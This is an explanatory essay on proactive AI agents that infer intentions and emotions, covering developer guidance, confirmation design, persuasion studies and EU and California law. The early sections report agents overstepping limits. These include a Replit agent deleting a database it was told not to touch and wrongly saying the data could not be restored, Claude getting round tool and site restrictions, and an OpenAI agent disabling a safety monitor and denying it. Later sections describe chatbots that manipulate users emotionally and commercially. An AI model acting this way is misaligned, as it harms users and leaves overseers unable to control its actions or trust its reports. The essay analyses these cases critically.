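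The monitoring figure is low partly because it counts completions (single outputs from the model), and a long task can take hundreds. If one completion in 10,000 got around a restriction, and each task took 200 independent completions, about 2% of tasks would be affected. The reported rate was below one in 10,000, so the same calculation would give a share below 2%. Monitoring can also miss cases, and most completions probably involve no restriction to get around.

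Agents have also overstepped when no one was testing for it. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

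In September 2026, OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes another case, which the company disclosed in October. An OpenAI agent had taken out a safety monitor and, when the matter came up, denied it.

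Developers choose which incidents to disclose, so a longer list may only mean that a company is more open. Most of these cases also involve coding and web agents. They show that capable models sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task, but we can't use them to estimate how often a household robot would open a cupboard it had been told to leave alone.

### What developers tell their models about reading requests

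Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on how far a model should go beyond a person's words. Anthropic's is in *Claude’s Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. OpenAI's is in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the changes and quotes many of them.

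| Issue | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Reading too literally | Giving one word to a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may want several | Following only the letter of an instruction in situations the user did not foresee |
| Reading too liberally | Changing an essay's content when the user asked for better flow | Privately deciding what someone "really" wants |
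| Underlying goals | While fixing one bug, point out others but don't necessarily fix them | Raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect |
| Ambiguity | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more than a simple task needs | Cover several readings where possible; otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative |
| Side effects and permission | Don't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request | Control side effects and tell the user about them; don't get around a prohibition by delegating |

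Askell and Carlsmith want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally", and OpenAI also warns against both extremes. OpenAI is more explicit about decisions the user has not made. Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Under that rule, a robot that expects the wearer to choose Darjeeling could suggest it but should not open the tin based only on that prediction.

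They differ more in method. Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer judgement to strict rules, because judgement can adapt to unforeseen situations. They accept that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate, and favour clear rules where mistakes would be severe. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The October revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice if users could already authorise the same side effects.

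In March 2026, OpenAI said it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Its revised Spec also requires a model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mistaking real systems for simulated ones contributed to incidents at Anthropic, where models that had wrongly been told they were in a simulation kept to their assigned exercises but acted on real systems.

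Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The teapot is a difficult case because people who agree that the robot should respect what the wearer wants and avoid needless questions can still disagree about whether a 0.80 probability justifies opening the last tin.

Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests to measure how well models follow OpenAI's document, though the tests predate the October revision.

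### Remedies and what they cost

An agent can show the goal it has inferred before it acts. The robot might say, "Black tea for two, in the blue pot." The wearer never gave this instruction herself, so hearing it lets her object to any part of it and gives her something to compare with the result. Adding the reason, such as "because you looked at the teapot", would help her see why the agent guessed wrong. However, the message takes some of her attention, and glasses without a display have to speak it aloud. It also helps only if she considers it critically, and the behavior of the supermarket shoppers suggests that people accept a plausible result more readily than designers might expect.

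Asking for confirmation is a stronger safeguard, because nothing happens until the person agrees. But people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading, which is called confirmation fatigue. The habit is reasonable if 95% of the proposed actions are right. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt measured something similar in 2013, using more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, compared with 33% for Firefox users. The two browsers had different users and warning designs, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it does show that warnings can fail to stop people most of the time.

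Asking the user to approve more steps can therefore let more serious mistakes through. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps a day, four of them irreversible, and 5% of each kind are wrong. If it asks about all 40 and a weary user catches 30% of the errors, 0.14 irreversible errors a day get through. If it asks about only the four and the user catches 80%, 0.04 do. These percentages are invented, but asking less often reduces irreversible errors whenever it leads the user to catch a larger share of them. However, 1.8 wrong reversible steps a day then go ahead without being checked first.

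This is an argument for asking the user to confirm only actions they can't undo. In VisionClaw's shopping example, the agent adds a product to the cart and leaves payment for later, which is a natural place to stop. Meta's Muse checks with the user before a purchase. Operator had a similar rule but didn't follow it, which is a reason to have the payment software block any purchase the user hasn't confirmed.

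Letting the user undo an action avoids the prompt. This suits drafts, calendar entries and files. Designers can sometimes extend it to other actions by adding a delay, as email services do when they hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send". It can't help with a remark the guest has already heard or tea leaves already wet, and it works only if someone notices the mistake. A person should also be able to undo an action without relying on the agent to say whether that is possible. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore his database, but he tried and recovered the data.

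A limit on scope restricts what the agent can do, whatever it infers. The wearer might let the robot use the kettle and one cupboard but not the good china, or let a shopping agent spend up to £10. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents with real websites. This prevents an agent from submitting a real form during those tests, but it also makes them less like real use, where an agent may need the live web.

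Scope limits can also reduce confirmation fatigue. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that running Claude Code inside a sandbox, which confines it to approved files and network connections, had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. However, someone has to choose the boundaries, and a limit protects people only if the agent can't get around it. The agent that used link shorteners got around a restriction on one of its tools.

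All these remedies can be overused. Askell and Carlsmith argue that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they list needless check-ins on simple tasks as one way a model can fail its user. Someone who knows that a request is vague may prefer one good attempt to a series of questions, especially if a bad one is easy to discard. The argument is strongest for people who use a robot because they can't easily do the task themselves. A wearer who has trouble lifting a kettle gains little from a robot that stops at every cupboard to ask permission, and she may have no other way to get the tea.

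The weak point of the argument is that developers and users don't suffer the same consequences. A cautious agent's questions annoy people immediately and visibly, while an overconfident agent may make mistakes that nobody notices or reports. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore see much more evidence for asking fewer questions than for asking more.

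## Manipulation, privacy and the law

An agent that detects that the wearer is tired can use this information to help her or to sell her something. It might put off its question about the milk, or it might suggest a tea subscription then because she is less likely to refuse. More accurate sensors would make it better at both helping her and selling to her.

### Using an estimate of mood against someone

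A seller could profit from a tiredness detector that is too inaccurate to use as a distress alarm, because a badly timed offer does the seller almost no harm, while a false alarm bothers the user. As an invented example, suppose the wearer is tired a tenth of the time and accepts 20% of offers when tired and 10% otherwise. Offers at random times then succeed 11% of the time. If the agent makes offers only when a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reports tiredness, half of them reach her when she is tired, and 15% succeed. With 70% on both measures, close to the accuracy of the pulse models described earlier, about 12% succeed.

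An agent could also prolong a conversation by raising something intriguing when the user's interest fades, or weaken a refusal by asking again more warmly when it detects hesitation in "no, thanks". The instructions for such behavior can be short. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), researchers gave a language model a target emotion to evoke in the user. The model had to keep talking until it inferred that the user had felt the emotion or five exchanges had passed, and it could not name the emotion.

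Considerate adaptation differs from manipulation mainly in whose goal it serves and whether the user would accept it if someone explained it. A user would probably be happy to learn that an agent talks less when she sounds rushed, but would probably object if she learned that it timed an offer for when she was tired and found it harder to say no. These two criteria can give different results. A fitness coaching agent that presses a reluctant user serves a goal the user chose, but the user may still resent its methods. An agent that mentions a shop's discount serves the shop, but most customers wouldn't mind.

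Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came close to testing whether people accept such influence once they know about it. They asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the chatbot came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% did, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its aim, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and people were very poor at identifying which books it had promoted.

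Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and chose again after the researchers explained the experiment. Between 30% and 39% kept the book at first. In the groups that faced active persuasion, the explanation lowered that share by about five percentage points, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. The books may have suited them, or the persuasion may have changed what they wanted. Acceptance afterwards is therefore weaker evidence than agreement beforehand. The chatbots in this study were effective without any information about participants' moods.

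### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner to talk to. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it, so companion apps can work without it.

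The audit can't establish that the companies planned these replies. On some apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of them created by users. A language model playing a needy character might produce such replies without any instruction to keep people talking.

The researchers then measured the effect on 1,161 people. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same replies, though the neutral one was slightly different, and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

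| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent after the goodbye | Wish to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
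| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

De Freitas and his co-workers summarise this as up to 14 times more engagement, which fits the number of messages. The longest average stay was about six times the neutral one, or 82 seconds longer. Part of that is ordinary conversation, since most people who hear there is one more thing will ask what it is. People stayed out of curiosity after the hint and mainly out of anger after the harsher replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations where people kept writing, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed polite as they did.

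The hint kept people longest and produced no detectable wish to stop using the app, so a company that watches only for angry customers would have no reason to drop it. It worked equally well after five or 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. The trigger in all these tests was an explicit goodbye. An agent that could detect boredom might intervene before the user decided to leave, but this study did not test that.

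### Does knowing more about someone make an agent more persuasive?

Most experiments on personalised persuasion give the model facts about a person, such as their age or opinions, but no readings of how they feel. The effects are mixed and often small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in which personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to persuade.

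Personal touches can make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people considered a flood-defence budget for a fictional city, first with advice from experts and then with an assistant that argued against it. The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral and impersonal. Relating its explanations to people's jobs or hobbies made it less persuasive, as did a warm tone, but combining the two largely removed the loss. In every version, most of those who had approved the experts' budget then rejected it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the right person raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less. An agent that misreads someone's mood and mentions it could lose persuasive power in the same way,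 though an offer that is only badly timed would carry less risk.

Influence may also be weaker in daily life than in an experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a study in which some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations. The result is reassuring about slow political influence, but less so about a single purchase, where an agent needs to persuade the user only once.

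Over several days, personalisation may affect what people tell a chatbot more than how they see it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use had more influence than personalisation on how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent it seemed, but personalised versions changed how people shared information and sought advice. An agent that gets people to disclose more also gains information it could use to persuade them later.

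### Experiments that use emotional signals

Only two of these studies adapted an agent's arguments to signals of emotion. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot talked to 42 students about sleep and caffeine. For 27 of them, software estimated emotions from their words, and the robot chose a reply to match. These students saw the robot as more empathetic, but it was not detectably more persuasive. With only 15 students in the comparison group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

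In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received measures of how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

Before they knew about the sensing, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people shifted an estimated 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07. They moved toward the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

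This still doesn't show that emotional readings made the difference. Whenever the model received the signals, it also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt, which could have changed its style whatever the readings were. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off, and people may have found statements more convincing. In an earlier check, judges noticed adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and the instruction to use them, 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the data alone. The readings therefore did affect what the model wrote, but they may not have contained any accurate information about the person.

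No experiment described here isolates the effect of a model's access to emotional readings. Researchers could do this by keeping the model's instructions the same and giving it either the person's own signals or someone else's, a test that UbiMyTherapist also needs.

Telling people about the sensing is not a complete safeguard either. After the disclosure, persuasiveness ratings fell and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, but Wei and colleagues found no sign that attitudes shifted less. The disclosure always came in the middle of the session, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change. One participant knew about the sensing but couldn't tell how the chatbot used it.

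### The case for reading emotions

The same abilities can help people who want them used. Someone might ask an agent to suggest a break when they are getting overwhelmed, or to contact a relative if they seem distressed and stop responding. People who find it hard to put feelings into words could benefit most. Wei and colleagues cite systems that use wearable data to coach people through stress or fatigue, and one that uses skin conductance and mouse movements to decide when to help someone with a survey.

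Some of the best evidence comes from MindShift, an app that tries to persuade people to use their phones less. In a five-week trial with 25 people, published in 2024, Ruolan Wu and colleagues compared it with a version that ignored mental states such as boredom and stress, and with fixed reminders. People accepted more of MindShift's interventions and spent about 7% to 10% less time on their phones. The trial was small, but its comparison is more direct than those in most studies of emotional support. MindShift's persuasion passes both tests for considerate adaptation because its users want to cut down and know what the app is for.

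The evidence that agents can notice serious distress is much weaker, and because such distress is rare, most alarms would be false. Physical conditions are easier to check. In the Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, watches checked about 419,000 people for irregular pulses and notified 0.5% of them. Of the 450 who then wore and returned a medical sensor, 34% had atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Detecting it benefits users, but it also means that pulse data can reveal a heart condition in someone who only wanted to time their runs.

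### Signals that people can't withhold

A person can refuse to answer a question, but they can't stop their pupils from widening or their pulse from rising. They can take off the device and perhaps lose the service, or let it record everything. Agreeing to one use also exposes facts they may not have thought about. Resting heart rate usually rises during pregnancy, a hand tremor can be a sign of Parkinson's disease, and a record of someone's gaze shows what caught their attention even when they would rather hide it.

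The glasses also record people who, unlike the wearer, didn't choose to use them, such as her sister. The microphones pick up the sister's voice when she says "no milk for me", and the camera records her face when she thinks nobody is looking. She can tell from the recording light that the camera is on, but not that software is estimating her mood or that the agent will remember what she drinks. In 2024 two Harvard students showed that camera glasses can also be used to identify strangers. They connected Meta's glasses to a face-search service, which let them find out who people were and look up personal details such as home addresses.

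Zhang and colleagues express the designer's problem as a formula in which the glasses should be as useful as possible within fixed limits on delay, energy use, heat, privacy risk and social disruption. If privacy is a limit, extra convenience can't justify exceeding it. But someone has to choose the limit, and the formula has a single figure for privacy risk. If a designer calculated that figure only for the wearer, the glasses could stay within the limit and still record every guest.

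### What on-device processing and deletion leave unsolved

A common protection is to process the signals on the device. The glasses could turn a minute of pulse data into the word "hurried", send only that word to the agent and delete the measurements. A thief or a curious employee at the company then can't recover the heart rhythm, and investigators can't make the company hand it over.

Small devices such as smart glasses have limited batteries and get hot, so they can run only small models, which did much worse than large ones at inferring goals in WAGIBench. Many systems, including VisionClaw, therefore send the data off the device. Local processing protects the data from outsiders, but the agent can still use what it infers against the user, for example by timing an offer for when the user is hurried.

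Deletion has similar gaps. Removing the recording doesn't remove an estimate the agent has already stored, or a preference it inferred from that estimate. The guest also can't request deletion if she doesn't know a record exists.

Wei and colleagues suggest showing a visible sign whenever an agent has access to body signals, letting users turn off the adaptation without losing the service, and logging which signals and instructions the model received. Keeping a log can conflict with deleting data, since the log preserves evidence of what the sensors did. The designer can reduce the conflict by recording, for example, that the model received pulse data at 4.10 p.m. and was instructed to adapt its tone, without keeping the pulse data itself. An investigator could then see that the agent used body signals just before it made an offer.

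### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, meaning personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Estimating anger from a voice or a face therefore counts, but estimating it from the wording of an email doesn't. The Act's explanatory notes also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the detection of a smile or gesture without inferring an emotion from it.

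Because the definition includes the word "intentions", a literal reading would cover a robot that infers from someone's gaze that they want tea. The explanatory notes suggest a narrower meaning, because all their examples are feelings, such as happiness, shame and amusement. Until a court or regulator settles the question, a company that sells such a robot can't be sure whether the rules on emotion recognition apply.

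Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines from that month, these exceptions do not cover general monitoring of stress, and a system for detecting burnout or depression at work is illegal. The notes to the Act justify the ban partly on the grounds that such systems are unreliable, as Barrett found with judgements based on faces. They also cite the imbalance of power, since an employee can rarely refuse.

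The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition outside these settings as high-risk, which means it is legal under certain conditions. Providers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for emotion recognition.

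Since 2 August 2026, a separate duty has required organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes a short extension for labelling synthetic content that doesn't cover the other transparency duties. For now, people therefore have a right to know about an emotion recognition system even though its maker doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk standards.

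The Act also bans manipulation, but only in serious cases. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques, or that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases, the system must also distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Selling someone an overpriced tea subscription would probably not cause enough harm to qualify, and the listed vulnerabilities do not include being in a bad mood. Fines for breaking these bans, including the one on emotion recognition at work, can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

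### California's AB 1883 and laws on neural data

California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the final text, which prohibits public and private employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to infer anyone's emotional state or to collect neural data. The text sets no start date, so the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule.

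The ban on inferring emotions is broader than the EU's in one respect. It doesn't depend on biometric data, so it would also prohibit software that rates employees' moods from their messages. The ban on neural data covers only data from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, not information inferred from other measurements. An EEG headset clearly collects neural data, but an ordinary optical pulse sensor probably doesn't. Muscle-sensing wristbands are harder to classify because they record electrical activity in muscle, which is triggered by nerves.

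The law exempts some work on aircraft and on defence, security and space products, where a federal law or contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary. It also allows tools "to ensure safety". An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly committee's analysis, allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. The final wording has no such clear condition, so an employer could argue that the law lets it monitor a crane driver's emotional state for safety.

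Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one worker, one day or one reading. An employer that monitored 50 people for 250 days could face up to $25,000 if each worker counted as one violation, or $6.25 million if each worker counted once per day. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. An earlier version also let employees sue, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that state Senate amendments removed that right. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover the penalty but doesn't clearly give them a way to sue.

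Other laws deal with neural data outside work. Colorado added it to the sensitive data in its privacy law in 2024, but only when a company uses it to identify someone. California gave consumers rights over neural data the same year, and Montana and Connecticut passed protections in 2025. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. These laws matter for headsets and perhaps wristbands, but most don't cover emotions that software infers from a face.

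### The same glasses at home and at work

Suppose a woman's glasses estimate her emotions from her voice and the pulse her watch measures. She uses them in her kitchen, and a café issues identical glasses to its staff.

| | Her own glasses, at home | The café's glasses, at work |
|---|---|---|
| EU: estimating the wearer's emotions | Legal, with high-risk duties for the provider from 2 December 2027 | Illegal, except for medical or safety reasons |
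| EU: estimating a guest's emotions | Legal, and the wearer has no duty under the Act to tell the guest | Outside the workplace ban, but the café has to tell the guest |
| California: estimating the wearer's emotions | AB 1883 doesn't apply | Illegal from 1 January 2027, unless the safety clause or an exemption applies |
| California: estimating a guest's emotions | AB 1883 doesn't apply | AB 1883 doesn't apply, because the guest is not an employee |

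The AI Act gives the sister little protection at home. The duty to inform applies to anyone who uses the system under their own authority, unless the use is personal. The company behind the assistant might have that duty, depending on how much control it has over the system. EU data protection law also exempts purely personal activities, but in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that a home security camera that also filmed the street did not qualify for this exemption. A wearer who records strangers outside may therefore have legal duties that she doesn't have at home.

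The law protects the wearer better against misuse of her data than against offers timed for when she is vulnerable. An agent that waits until she is tired to make an offer may not count as an emotion recognition system in the EU, because fatigue is a physical state. Older consumer law might help in extreme cases, because it prohibits traders from knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. A seller whose agent had detected grief would find it hard to deny knowing about it, but ordinary tiredness would probably not be serious enough.

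At the café, the employer can still use the glasses to identify a teapot or show a recipe, as long as it turns off the emotion estimates for staff. In California, a companion law, AB 1331, also requires it to turn off surveillance tools during breaks and bans monitoring in break rooms and changing areas (Employment Practices Solutions, *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace*, 2026).

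The cases overlap when an employee wears her own glasses to work. If only she sees their estimates of her stress, AB 1883 doesn't apply, because her employer isn't using the tool. If her manager asks staff to share their stress scores, the employer is arguably using it, even though it didn't buy the glasses.
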